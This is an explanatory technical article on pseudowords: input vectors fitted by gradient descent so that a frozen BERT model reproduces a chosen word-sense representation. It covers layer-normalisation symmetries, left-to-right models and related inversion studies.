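# Pseudowords: optimising an input vector so that a language model represents a chosen word sense

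## Tokens, input vectors and contextual representations

In language model research, a pseudoword is a vector (a list of numbers) that stands in for a word at a model's input. Researchers optimise the vector, adjusting its numbers until the model represents the word in one particular meaning, for example "in" as a word for time rather than for place. Karidi, Zhou and colleagues introduced the technique, which they called Masked Pseudoword Probing, in *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021). They used it to study where the meanings of ambiguous English words lie in the vector space of BERT, a language model from Google. The term is older than the technique. Psycholinguists use "pseudoword" for pronounceable non-words such as "blick", and researchers in word sense disambiguation use it for artificial ambiguous words made by fusing two real ones.

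The technique depends on the distinction between two vectors that BERT uses for a word. BERT looks up the input vector, which is the same in every sentence, and computes the contextual representation from the word and the rest of the sentence.

### From a sentence to input vectors

BERT operates on tokens, the items of a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words have a token each, and a tokenizer splits rarer words into fragments. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), who introduced the model in *BERT*, give the vocabulary size as 30,000. Karidi and colleagues used a version that distinguishes capital from small letters and has a slightly smaller vocabulary. The settings file of a model derived from that version, Hugging Face's *bert-base-cased-squad2 / config.json*, gives its size as 28,996.

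One of their example sentences is "The event is in October." BERT receives it as eight tokens: the five words, the full stop, and a marker that the software adds at each end. If the opening marker is token 0, "in" is token 4 and "October" is token 5.

The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding table, which has 768 numbers for every entry in the vocabulary, about 22 million in all. This row is the token's input vector, or static embedding. Training sets its values, which afterwards do not change from sentence to sentence.

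Two more vectors go on top. Attention, the mechanism that comes next, is by itself indifferent to word order. For this reason Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer design on which BERT rests, added to each token a vector that depends only on its position. BERT has a learned position vector for each of 512 places. It also has two segment vectors, which mark whether a token belongs to the first or the second of two texts, because part of BERT's training used pairs of texts. In a single sentence every token gets the first of these. The sum at position $i$ is

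$$\mathbf{s}_i = \mathbf{z}_i + \mathbf{p}_i + \mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the input vector, $\mathbf{p}_i$ the position vector and $\mathbf{g}$ the segment vector.

The next step is layer normalisation, as one can read off from Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, part of the software library with which Karidi's team ran the model. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed this operation to make training faster and more stable. It shifts and rescales a vector so that its components have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and then applies a learned gain and a learned offset to each component. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the form that transformers use. For a vector $\mathbf{s}$ with $d$ components,

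$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(s_k-\mu)^2, \qquad \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{s})_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{s_k-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_k$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the gain, $\beta_k$ the offset, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Without the gain and offset, layer normalisation turns the vector (1, 3, 5, 7), which has mean 4 and variance 5, into about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The vectors (2, 6, 10, 14) and (11, 13, 15, 17) give the same result, up to the effect of $\epsilon$, because layer normalisation removes a vector's overall scale and any constant added to all its components. But BERT normalises the sum of the three vectors, so doubling the input vector alone changes the result.

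This arithmetic does not require $\mathbf{z}_i$ to be a row of the embedding table. Hugging Face's documentation page *BERT* describes an option to supply vectors directly instead of looking them up. The code then adds the position and segment vectors as usual.

### Attention and contextual representations

The eight normalised vectors pass through twelve layers, each of which has two parts. The first part is attention, which moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $\mathbf{q}$, a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value $\mathbf{v}$. For position $i$ it takes the dot product of the query with the key at every position $j$, turns these products into weights, and adds up the values in proportion:

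$$\mathbf{a}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The number $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. The weights are positive and sum to one. "In" has eight weights, and if the one on position 5 is large, much of what attention contributes at "in" comes from "October". Each layer of BERT does this twelve times in parallel, with different matrices and $d_k = 64$, then combines the results.

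The second part is a small network that works on each position separately. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, then reduces it back to 768. After each part, the model adds the part's input to its output and normalises again. The twelfth layer outputs eight vectors, one for each position, and the vector at position 4 is the contextual representation of "in" in this sentence.

BERT's attention is bidirectional, so every position draws on the words to its left and right. Many other language models, including the GPT family, have left-to-right attention, where a position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implemented this in one half of their model by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero.

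In a left-to-right model, the vector at "in" depends only on "The event is in", so at every layer it is the same in "The event is in October" as in "The event is in London". In BERT the two vectors can differ, because attention also reaches the word after "in".

### Predicting a masked word

A model with bidirectional attention can't be trained in the usual way, by predicting the next word, because that word is already part of its input. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to fill in blanks instead. They picked 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. They replaced 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

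To predict a masked word, the model takes the output vector at the masked position, applies one more small transformation with layer normalisation, and computes the dot product of the result with every row of the embedding table, the same table that supplies the input vectors. The model adds a token-specific constant to each dot product to get that token's score. A softmax (the same exponential formula that produces the attention weights) then turns the scores into probabilities.

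These probabilities are often spread over many words. For "Hello I'm a ___ model", Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)* lists "fashion" first with 9%, then "new" and "male" with about 6% each. For "The event is in ___", Karidi and colleagues report that the five likeliest words are "progress", "June", "July", "April" and "September". Four are months and none is a place, although "London" would fit just as well. So with the ordinary input vector for "in", the model ranks times above places in this sentence.

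### One input vector, several senses

A word sense is one of a word's distinct meanings. *Word Senses and WordNet* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "mouse", which can mean a small rodent or a device for moving a cursor. Prepositions and common verbs are also ambiguous, but less obviously. For example, "in" has a temporal sense in "The event is in October" and a locative (place) sense in "The event is in London".

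Karidi and colleagues wrote pairs of short sentences in which one word determines the sense of another. "The book is for Lisa" names a recipient, while "The book is for reading" names a purpose. "I started the car" is about a device, while "I started the book" is about something to read. They call the ambiguous word the focus token and the word that determines its sense the cue token. They chose pairs with clear contrasts and did not try to cover every sense of a word. They acknowledge that senses need not have sharp boundaries.

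The embedding table has only one row for "in", so every sense of the word shares it. In *Contextualized Embeddings and Transformer Networks*, Surdeanu and Valenzuela-Escárcega (2024) make the same point about "bank", which gets a single static vector for both the financial institution and the side of a river.

In the two sentences about the event, "in" is at position 4 and has the same input vector, position vector and segment vector, so the same 768 numbers enter the first layer there. The sentences differ only at position 5, where one has "October" and the other has "London". Any difference between the two contextual representations of "in" at the output must therefore have come through attention, either directly from position 5 or through other tokens.

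### Gradient descent on an input

A pseudoword replaces the input vector at position 4. Researchers find it with gradient descent, the method that also trains the model. Gradient descent lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when each adjustable number changes slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every adjustable number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

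In ordinary training the adjustable numbers are the model's weights $\theta$, and the inputs are given. For a pseudoword it is the other way round:

$$\text{training: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} \qquad\qquad \text{pseudoword: } \mathbf{z} \leftarrow \mathbf{z} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{z}}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the size of the step. The standard algorithm for computing gradients works backwards from the loss through all the layers, and it can carry on to the input vector just as it can stop at the weights. In the second case the model is frozen: its roughly 110 million weights keep their trained values, and only 768 numbers change. Any change in the model's predictions must then come from the new vector.

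Gradient descent can adjust an input vector because the vector can change by any small amount, and the model's output changes smoothly with it. Tokens are discrete, so a token such as "in" can't be adjusted this way. Karidi and colleagues point out that their technique needs only a model whose output changes smoothly with its input vectors, so it is not tied to BERT.

### Points that belong to no sentence

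The method works at the input because the output space is hard to inspect directly. Karidi and colleagues wanted to know whether the contextual representations of a word fall into regions, one for each sense. Running BERT on many sentences that contain "in" and collecting the word's vectors shows which of them lie close together. Each vector corresponds to a known sentence, but the space between the vectors remains unexplored.

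Nearly all vectors of 768 numbers are not the contextual representation of any word. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens from a finite vocabulary, so it can produce only a finite, though enormous, number of contextual representations, whereas the vectors form a continuum. If we move the representation of "in" from "The event is in London" a small distance in some direction, the new point will almost certainly not represent any word in any sentence. The paper calls such vectors "disembodied", and it is unclear what could make one of them temporal, locative or neither.

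BERT's prediction step does little to distinguish the two senses of "in", because it estimates which token stands at that position, and the correct token is "in" for both. Changing the output vector for "in" also cannot affect the prediction at position 5, because no attention layer follows. A vector can influence the predictions for other words only if it enters the model before an attention layer.

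Another option is a probing classifier, a small model trained to predict a property, such as the sense of a word, from a representation. It will assign a label to any point, but the label depends on the classifier and its training examples as well as on BERT. Karidi and colleagues cite several criticisms along these lines. A probe may rely on accidental correlations in its data, and its success does not establish that BERT itself uses the information. These worries seem especially serious for a point far from every real representation, since there is no sentence against which to check the label.

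The pseudoword method searches for an input vector that makes the frozen model reproduce a given contextual representation, and then explores the space of input vectors. A vector from this space can be used in a sentence even if it matches no token, although BERT received only rows of its embedding table during training. The vector passes through all twelve layers and affects which words BERT predicts for the blank after "The event is in", which may be cities, months, or words that make no sense there.

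## Fitting an input vector to a target representation

The search for a pseudoword begins with an ordinary run of BERT. One gives the model "The event is in October." and stores the contextual representation of "in", at position 4. This stored vector is the target representation, $\mathbf{x}_t$. The task is then to find an input vector that makes BERT produce $\mathbf{x}_t$ again when it takes the place of the usual vector for "in". Karidi and colleagues write the task as

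$$\mathbf{z}^* = \underset{\mathbf{z}\in\mathbb{R}^{768}}{\arg\min}\ \lVert \mathrm{BERT}(\mathbf{z}) - \mathbf{x}_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbb{R}^{768}$ is the set of all lists of 768 real numbers, the double bars denote the length of a vector, and "arg min" means the $\mathbf{z}$ that makes the expression smallest. The squared length is the sum of 768 squared differences. $\mathrm{BERT}(\mathbf{z})$ is the output at the focus token's position when $\mathbf{z}$ is the input vector there. The notation omits the rest of the sentence, but the same $\mathbf{z}$ gives a different output in a different sentence.

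### The procedure

Written as an algorithm, the search has seven steps.

1. Run BERT on the sentence with its ordinary input vectors and store $\mathbf{x}_t$.
2. Add a row to the embedding table for a new placeholder token, and fill it with random numbers.
3. Put the placeholder in the focus token's position. Leave the other tokens as they are, including the cue token.
4. Run BERT on the altered sentence and compute the squared distance between the output at that position and $\mathbf{x}_t$.
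5. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the new row, and move the row a small step in the direction that lowers the distance. Keep all other parameters fixed.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until some stopping rule applies.
7. Do all this from five random starts, and keep the row with the smallest final distance.

In the example, BERT receives the vectors for "The", "event" and "is", then $\mathbf{z}$, then the vectors for "October" and the full stop, with a marker at each end. Position 4 gets the same position and segment vectors as in the first run. The other seven positions start with the same vectors as in that run, but their vectors change from the first layer onward because they attend to position 4. Position 4 attends to them in the next layer, so $\mathbf{z}$ affects the final output at position 4 partly through the other positions. The loss does not include the other seven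 output vectors.

If we write $f(\mathbf{z})$ for $\mathrm{BERT}(\mathbf{z})$ and $L$ for the squared distance, the gradient in step 5 is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{z}} = 2\,J^{\top}\big(f(\mathbf{z})-\mathbf{x}_t\big), \qquad J_{ab} = \frac{\partial f_a}{\partial z_b}$$

The term in brackets is the remaining error, with one number for each output component. Each entry of the matrix $J$ is the rate at which one output component changes with one input component. Multiplying the error by the transpose of $J$ converts it into a direction in the input space. $J$ has about 590,000 entries, but the backward pass computes the product without calculating each entry separately.

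The gradient can vanish while the error is still large. The search then stalls at a point where no small step helps, even though a much better vector may exist elsewhere. This is the usual reason for trying several random starts.

A search that started from the ordinary vector for "in" would end immediately, because step 4 would repeat step 1 and the distance would be zero. Karidi and colleagues report that their pseudowords, found from random starting vectors, differ from the ordinary input vectors, so a target can have more than one solution.

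They also check that BERT's prediction for the focus position still concentrates on "in" when the pseudoword is in place. In the original sentence, a close fit nearly guarantees this, because BERT computes that prediction from the vector the search reproduced. They mask "October" only after the fit, then look at what BERT predicts in its place.

BERT uses the same table for input vectors and predictions, so the extra row also makes the pseudoword a candidate for every blank unless the software keeps the two uses separate. Supplying the vector directly, without adding a row, avoids this.

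### Settings that the 2021 paper leaves out

Karidi and colleagues describe step 5 only as standard gradient-based optimisation. They do not give the optimiser, its learning rate, the distribution of the random starts, the stopping rule or the final distances, or state which layer supplies $\mathbf{x}_t$. The notation suggests the last layer, and an illustration in the paper labels the vectors "contextualized outputs". Their presentation slides add only that the example has $t=4$ and $d=768$. A reader who wants the settings has to turn to the code released with the paper.

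The final distances are the most important missing detail, because a large distance would mean that $\mathbf{z}^*$ reproduces some other vector and that its link to the representation of "in" in this sentence is weaker than the equation suggests. The reported predictions are indirect evidence of a reasonable fit, but they don't show how close it was.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a similar fit, with published settings, that gives some idea of what can go wrong. Słowikowski and Majewski asked whether someone who intercepts a model's internal vectors could recover the input text. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, a left-to-right model from OpenAI whose vectors also have 768 components. They went through a text one position at a time, fitting an input vector to each last-layer vector and then looking for a real token close to the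 result.

They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number separately. With Adam alone, the loss often rose sharply early on and the search diverged. Capping the size of the gradient and gradually lowering the learning rate from 0.05 made the search stable. Starting from zeros or the vector of a random token worked better than starting from random Gaussian numbers.

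Słowikowski and Majewski stopped a search when the mean squared error fell below 0.0001, or after 1,000 steps. The mean is taken over 768 dimensions, so this threshold corresponds to a distance of about 0.28 in the notation used above. Many searches never reached it. Most of the difficult words were common function words such as "the", "and" and "of", which is a little worrying for a method whose test words include "in", "for" and "with". The difficulty may not apply to the BERT experiments, because Słowikowski and Majewski used another model and needed to identify the exact token. Still, a comparison of the distances for prepositions and verbs in the BERT experiments would be useful.

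The share of ten-token texts recovered without error also rose with the number of steps, from about 14% with 250 steps to 84% with 2,000. The instructions for *One-Token Approximation*, software for a related fit, recommend 4,000 iterations for BERT and 8,000 for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type.

The fitting takes little compute. Słowikowski and Majewski needed about 15 seconds per token for 1,000 steps on one graphics card, including the search for the matching token. At that pace, five starts for each of the 94 sentences in the BERT team's first experiment would take about two hours.

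*Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (2024) describes a fit of the same kind that minimises the sum of absolute differences instead of the squared distance. Both measures are zero at an exact solution, but they can favour different vectors when the fit is imperfect, because squaring gives more weight to large errors in single components.

### Why the vector need not come from the vocabulary

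The search can range over all of $\mathbb{R}^{768}$, not just the embedding table's roughly 29,000 rows, because the lookup is a separate first step. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) writes this step as $\mathbf{E} = \mathbf{X}\mathbf{M}$, where $\mathbf{M}$ is the embedding table and $\mathbf{X}$ has one row for each token in the sentence, with a 1 in that token's column and zeros elsewhere. The product copies the right rows of the table into $\mathbf{E}$. Only $\mathbf{X}$ has to be discrete, and the layers that follow accept any real numbers in $\mathbf{E}$.

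That work instead aimed to find the input that most strongly activates a chosen neuron. One of its methods adjusted the vectors in $\mathbf{E}$ by gradient steps while the model stayed fixed. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word's vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. This was a drawback for researchers who wanted readable words. Karidi and colleagues don't need their vectors to match a word, because they learn about a vector from its effect on BERT's predictions.

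For the gradient to exist, everything after the lookup must be differentiable. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved something stronger for left-to-right transformers with smooth activation functions. The output is a real-analytic function of the input vectors and the weights together, which means that near every point a convergent power series describes it exactly. They go through the components one by one. The matrix products are polynomials, attention adds exponentials and division, and layer normalisation adds a reciprocal square root that the constant $\epsilon$ keeps away from zero. Combining such functions gives another real-analytic function. BERT consists of the same kinds of component, and allowing attention to later positions doesn't affect the argument. (The title refers to another result in the paper, about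 texts made of real tokens. It does not say that only one vector in $\mathbb{R}^{768}$ can produce a given output.)

Karidi and colleagues call their extension of BERT's inputs a "continuation". In mathematics, a continuation extends a function to a larger domain and keeps its values on the original one. Here the original domain is the set of vocabulary vectors, and the larger one is the set of all vectors of the same dimension, which the team calls the input space. Infinitely many smooth functions agree on any finite set of points, so BERT's outputs for its vocabulary vectors do not by themselves determine its outputs for other vectors. The network's formulas do determine them, since one can substitute any $\mathbf{z}$ and compute the result. But training shaped those formulas only through vocabulary vectors, so the outputs for other vectors are a by-product and may not be meaningful.

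The inverse image of a vector $\mathbf{x}$ under a function $f$ is the set of all inputs that $f$ maps to $\mathbf{x}$. Karidi and colleagues describe pseudowords as inverse images of BERT, though strictly a pseudoword is a single member of such a set, and only if the distance reaches zero. When the search stops at a small positive distance, $\mathbf{z}^*$ lies in the inverse image of a vector near $\mathbf{x}_t$. They also write that BERT is not invertible, but that treating it as a continuous function "allows us to invert it". These statements are compatible because BERT has no inverse function that assigns a unique input to each output, but one can still search for an input that produces a particular output.

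### Models that read from left to right

The search requires access to the model's weights, because the backward pass goes through every layer. A service that only accepts and returns text is not enough. Karidi and colleagues state only one condition, differentiability. But for the pseudoword to capture a sense, the target must also contain the information that determines that sense, as it can in BERT.

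In a left-to-right model it cannot when the cue comes later. The vector for "in" is the same before "October" as before "London", so the two sentences give the same target. They also give the same $f(\mathbf{z})$ for every $\mathbf{z}$, since the last word cannot affect that either:

$$\mathbf{x}_t^{\text{October}} = \mathbf{x}_t^{\text{London}}, \qquad \lVert f_{\text{October}}(\mathbf{z}) - \mathbf{x}_t^{\text{October}}\rVert^2 = \lVert f_{\text{London}}(\mathbf{z}) - \mathbf{x}_t^{\text{London}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{z}$$

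The two searches are one and the same. They may return different vectors, but only because of their random starts.

The search would still run without visible problems, and it might even reach a distance of zero. But a left-to-right model predicts the next word from the last-layer vector at the current position. If the target comes from that layer and $\mathbf{z}^*$ reproduces it exactly, the model's next-word predictions after "The event is in" are the same as with the ordinary vector for "in".

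This affects all the example pairs that Karidi and colleagues print, such as "I started the car" and "I started the book". The cues are the objects, which in English usually follow their verbs and prepositions. In Japanese, particles follow their nouns and verbs come last, so the cue would usually come before the target word.

In English, one fix is to put the cue first. In "October is the month that the event is in" and "London is the city that the event is in", a left-to-right model can use the cue when it computes the vector for the final "in". But the model then can't predict the cue from the pseudoword, because the cue comes earlier. One would have to move the fitted vector into "The event is in" and look at the next word the model predicts, and a vector fitted to one sentence may not work in another. One could also compute the target with the cue present but fit the vector in a sentence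 without it. The ordinary vector for "in" would then generally no longer be a solution, and the new vector would have to supply what the cue contributed.

The other fix is to take the target from a later position. In "The event is in October.", the vector at the full stop can draw on both "in" and "October". One would store that vector and search for an input vector at "in" that reproduces it. But the full stop also attends to "October" directly, so its vector may depend only slightly on the input at "in".

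Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, used later positions in this way for another purpose, which was to add new words to a model's vocabulary. Their example is "palatable", which the tokenizer splits into "pal", "at" and "able". They run the frozen model on a text with the three fragments and store the vectors at later positions. Then they replace the fragments with one new token and adjust its input vector $\mathbf{e}$ to minimise

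$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} \lVert \mathbf{h}_i(\mathbf{e}) - \mathbf{h}_j \rVert^2$$

averaged over up to 25 short texts. Here $\mathbf{h}_j$ is a stored vector and $\mathbf{h}_i(\mathbf{e})$ is the vector for the same word in the shortened text. The indices differ because one token has replaced three. $M$ contains only pairs at positions that attend to the new token.

The method worked well on seven of the eight models with reported definitions. When these seven were asked to define the new biomedical words, a larger model judged about 85% of their definitions correct. It judged none correct for the eighth, Llama3.2-3B. That model uses the same embedding table for input and prediction, as BERT does, and nothing in the objective limits the length of $\mathbf{e}$. One new vector became so long that the model produced that vector's token every time. Another model with a shared table did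 not have this problem. Adding a next-word prediction term to the loss largely fixed it.

These experiments also provide evidence about two of the settings missing from the BERT paper, the starting vector and the target layer. Starting from the average of the fragments' vectors gave better results than starting from a random vector. In one model that Dobler and colleagues examined layer by layer, targets from the last layer gave slightly worse results than targets from earlier layers, possibly because the last layer specialises in predicting the next word.

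Their set-up is useful for word senses because the three original vectors do not fit into one position. The search therefore cannot return the old input, and $\mathbf{e}$ has to carry what the fragments contributed together. A version for senses could combine the two repairs by taking target vectors from later positions in a text where the cue comes first, and fitting $\mathbf{e}$ in the same text without the cue.

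## Why many input vectors fit the same target

Karidi and colleagues point out that the ordinary input vector for "in" already fits the target exactly. They add that there is no reason for the pseudoword to lie near it.

Nothing in the objective favours a vector with only one sense. The ordinary vector for "in" covers every sense of the word and gets the best possible score. A vector that meant only "in" as a word for time could equal that score but not beat it. If the search returns a sense-specific vector, it must be because of where the search starts and where it stops.

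### How a search can end at a sense-specific vector

During the fit, BERT can still attend to "October", so the temporal part of the target can come from that cue, from the input vector at "in", or from both. The loss depends only on the total.

In a toy model, the temporal content of the output at "in" is a single number, $v + wc$. The input vector supplies $v$ by itself, and $w$ is how strongly the position draws on the next one. The number $c$ is 1 if the next position holds "October" and 0 if it holds a mask. The input vector determines both $v$ and $w$, and the target value is 1.

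The ordinary vector might have $v=0$ and $w=1$. A vector with $v=1$ and $w=0$ fits equally well, as does any other with $v+w=1$. The first two vectors give different outputs only when someone masks "October", which drops the first vector's output to 0 but leaves the second's at 1.

Gradient descent on $(v+w-1)^2$ changes $v$ and $w$ at the same rate. It moves from $v=w=0$ to $v=w=0.5$, but stays at $v=0$, $w=1$ if it starts there. So if neither source supplies the temporal content at the start, the final vector carries half of it, although the loss contains no term for this. BERT is far more complicated, but Karidi and colleagues find that their pseudowords usually shift its predictions towards the original sense after masking, as one would expect if their searches ended at vectors with a fairly large $v$.

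Different random starts can end at different vectors, as also happens with soft prompts (input vectors trained so that a frozen model performs a task). Keeping the vector with the lowest loss selects the search that converged best, but that vector may not have the clearest sense. The masked predictions for all five starts would be useful to see.

A search that stops early, at a positive distance, has not found a solution, and the leftover error may affect the sense of the vector. In the toy model, a search from $v=w=0$ that stops halfway ends at $v=w=0.25$, with half the temporal content of the full run. In BERT, the error could either strengthen or weaken the sense. Recording the loss and the masked predictions throughout the fit would show whether the sense becomes clearer or fades as the distance approaches zero.

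### Inputs that layer normalisation makes equal

Apart from any differences in where searches end, BERT has a family of input vectors that are exactly equivalent, or nearly so. It comes from the first layer normalisation, which BERT applies to the sum $\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{z}+\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{g}$ before anything else uses it. Take any number $a>0$ and any number $b$, write $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector whose components are all 1, and let

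$$\mathbf{z}' = a(\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{g}) + b\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{g}$$

BERT adds $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ to this vector, so the new sum is $a\mathbf{s}+b\mathbf{1}$. Its mean is $a\mu+b$ and its standard deviation is $a\sigma$, so both $a$ and $b$ cancel:

$$\frac{(a s_k + b) - (a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{s_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A negative $a$ would reverse the sign. The shift by $b$ has no effect, even with the small constant $\epsilon$ in BERT's formula. Scaling by $a$ has the same effect as replacing $\epsilon$ by $\epsilon/a^2$, a change that is negligible unless $a$ is very small.

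For example, with three components, the sums (1, 2, 3) and (3, 5, 7) both normalise to about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), because the second is twice the first plus 1 in each component. If $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{g}$ is (1, 0, 1), these sums come from two different input vectors, (0, 2, 2) and (2, 5, 6), and every later layer receives the same numbers from both.

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes how subtracting the mean projects a vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$, and how dividing by the standard deviation then gives the result a length of exactly $\sqrt{d}$. According to *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020), saving the mean and the standard deviation makes layer normalisation reversible. BERT doesn't save these two quantities, which $b$ and $a$ change.

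The equivalence generally fails at another position. If the position vector is $\mathbf{p}'$ instead of $\mathbf{p}$, the sum for $\mathbf{z}'$ becomes

$$\mathbf{z}'+\mathbf{p}'+\mathbf{g} = a(\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{p}'+\mathbf{g}) + b\mathbf{1} + (1-a)(\mathbf{p}'-\mathbf{p})$$

and layer normalisation does not in general remove the last term. In the example, let $\mathbf{p}'+\mathbf{g}$ be (0, 1, 0). The sums are then (0, 3, 2) and (2, 6, 6), which normalise to about (−1.34, 1.07, 0.27) and (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71). Only a pure shift, with $a=1$, works at every position. Two pseudowords that are interchangeable in the original sentence can therefore behave differently in a sentence where the word comes earlier or later.

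The random start largely determines which member of the family a search returns. The loss stays constant along the family, so its gradient has no component in either direction:

$$\nabla L\cdot\mathbf{1} = 0, \qquad \nabla L\cdot\mathbf{s} = 0$$

Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the mean of the components of $\mathbf{z}$. It also cannot shorten $\mathbf{s}$, because each step is at right angles to $\mathbf{s}$ and makes it slightly longer. A starting vector drawn from a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions has a length of about 28, and that excess length would remain throughout the optimisation. Adam rescales each component separately, so both quantities can drift, but neither affects how well the vector fits the target.

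In the 2021 paper, Karidi and colleagues measured Euclidean and cosine distances between the pseudowords and the ordinary input vectors, and concluded that the two differ. The distances alone do not show that BERT treats them differently. Adding 10 to every component of the vector for "in" moves it by about 277 and turns it towards $\mathbf{1}$, which changes the cosine, but this has no effect on BERT's output. A better comparison would measure the distance after layer normalisation.

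Many later models lack the full symmetry because they also carry the raw vector forward. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, distinguish two arrangements for a model part $f$:

$$\text{Pre-LayerNorm: } f(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}))+\mathbf{x} \qquad\qquad \text{Post-LayerNorm: } \mathrm{LN}(f(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{x})$$

BERT's layers have the second arrangement. GPT-style models have the first, in which $f$ receives the same normalised vector for $\mathbf{x}$ and $a\mathbf{x}+b\mathbf{1}$, but the model then adds $f$'s output to the original vectors, which differ. Suppose $f$ returns (1, 0, 0) for both (1, 2, 3) and (3, 5, 7). The sums are (2, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7), which still differ after the next normalisation.

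The shift by $b$ can remain a symmetry of such a model, because every later layer normalisation removes the shift, and a final normalisation, if there is one, removes it from the output. The latest Llama models lack even this symmetry. They use a variant called RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting the mean, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains.

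### Counting the remaining solutions

The family has two free parameters, $a$ and $b$, so each solution belongs to a half-plane of equivalent solutions. Some solutions may also lie outside the half-plane that contains the ordinary vector.

The input vector has 768 components, but layer normalisation removes two degrees of freedom, which leaves 766 unknowns. BERT's last layer also ends with layer normalisation, so its outputs have 766 degrees of freedom. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes the surface they lie on as the intersection of a hyperplane and a hyperellipsoid. The fit therefore amounts to 766 equations in 766 unknowns.

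With as many equations as unknowns, one would expect isolated solutions. The inverse function theorem implies that if the matrix of derivatives between the two 766-dimensional surfaces is invertible at a solution, the map is one-to-one nearby, so no other solution can lie close to that one, apart from those in its own half-plane. But the theorem does not rule out solutions further away. For example, $x^2=1$ is one equation in one unknown, and it has two solutions, $1$ and $-1$.

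Topology gives a slightly stronger result. If we ignore $\epsilon$, BERT maps one 766-dimensional sphere to another, up to stretching and shifting. Consider the same situation with circles. Suppose a point goes once round the first circle while its image moves along the second without covering all of it. The image has to turn back, so it passes almost every point it reaches at least twice. The argument extends to spheres of any dimension, so if there is even one point on the output sphere that BERT can't reach by changing the vector at "in", almost every target it can reach has at least two separate solutions.

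It is unclear whether such a point exists. Jiang and Haghtalab use related topological tools to prove that Pre-LayerNorm blocks can produce every output, but their theorem does not apply to BERT, which places LayerNorm differently.

Near-solutions are probably more important in practice, because a search stops at some positive distance from the target. A small change $\Delta$ to a solution moves the output by about $\lVert J\Delta\rVert$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives from the fitting procedure. In some directions this can be much smaller than $\lVert\Delta\rVert$. If moving the input by one unit moves the output by only 0.01, a tolerance of 0.28, the threshold in the GPT-2 fits of Słowikowski and Majewski, allows the input to move 28 units, provided the map stays roughly linear that far. A region of acceptable vectors therefore surrounds every solution, and it is long in the directions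 where the output changes little.

Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, followed such flat directions in BERT models. At each step they computed the matrix $J^\top J$, whose eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the directions in which the output does not change to first order. They then moved a short distance along one of these, chosen at random, and repeated the process up to 1,000 times. In a test with eight sentences and a BERT model for hate speech detection, the score for the original class stayed roughly constant along these paths and fell along paths in other directions. The test is fairly indirect because they converted the altered vectors back into words before measuring the scores.

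A classifier's output consists of only a few numbers, so nearly every input direction has to be flat to first order. A target with 766 degrees of freedom is much more restrictive, and these experiments don't show how flat the map to such a target is. The singular values of $J$ at the ordinary vector for "in" would measure this directly, and the matrix is small enough that calculating them takes little compute.

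### Attempts to recover an input from hidden states

Some researchers have tried to recover a text by gradient descent on input vectors. If many input vectors fit the same hidden states (the vectors inside the model), this search should often return the wrong words.

In *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, Benjamin Badger ran this test on small Llama-style transformers with eight layers, trained on simple children's stories. He started from random input vectors for the whole text, took 500 gradient steps towards the last layer's outputs, and converted the result back into tokens. This recovered little or none of the text from the transformers, though training improved the results somewhat. Badger also tested masked mixers, which replace attention with fixed learned weights between positions. Recovery was almost perfect on untrained mixers and remained nearly as good on larger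 ones after training.

To check the leftover loss, Badger added noise to the true input vectors, usually too little to change the tokens, and measured how far the output moved. The search was supposed to get closer to the target than these noisy vectors did. When a search passes this check but still returns the wrong tokens, it has found distant vectors that fit better than slightly noisy copies of the true ones. Near-flat directions could explain this, but BERT's normalisation family can't, because Llama-style models carry the raw vector forward. Badger acknowledges that another recovery method might give different results.

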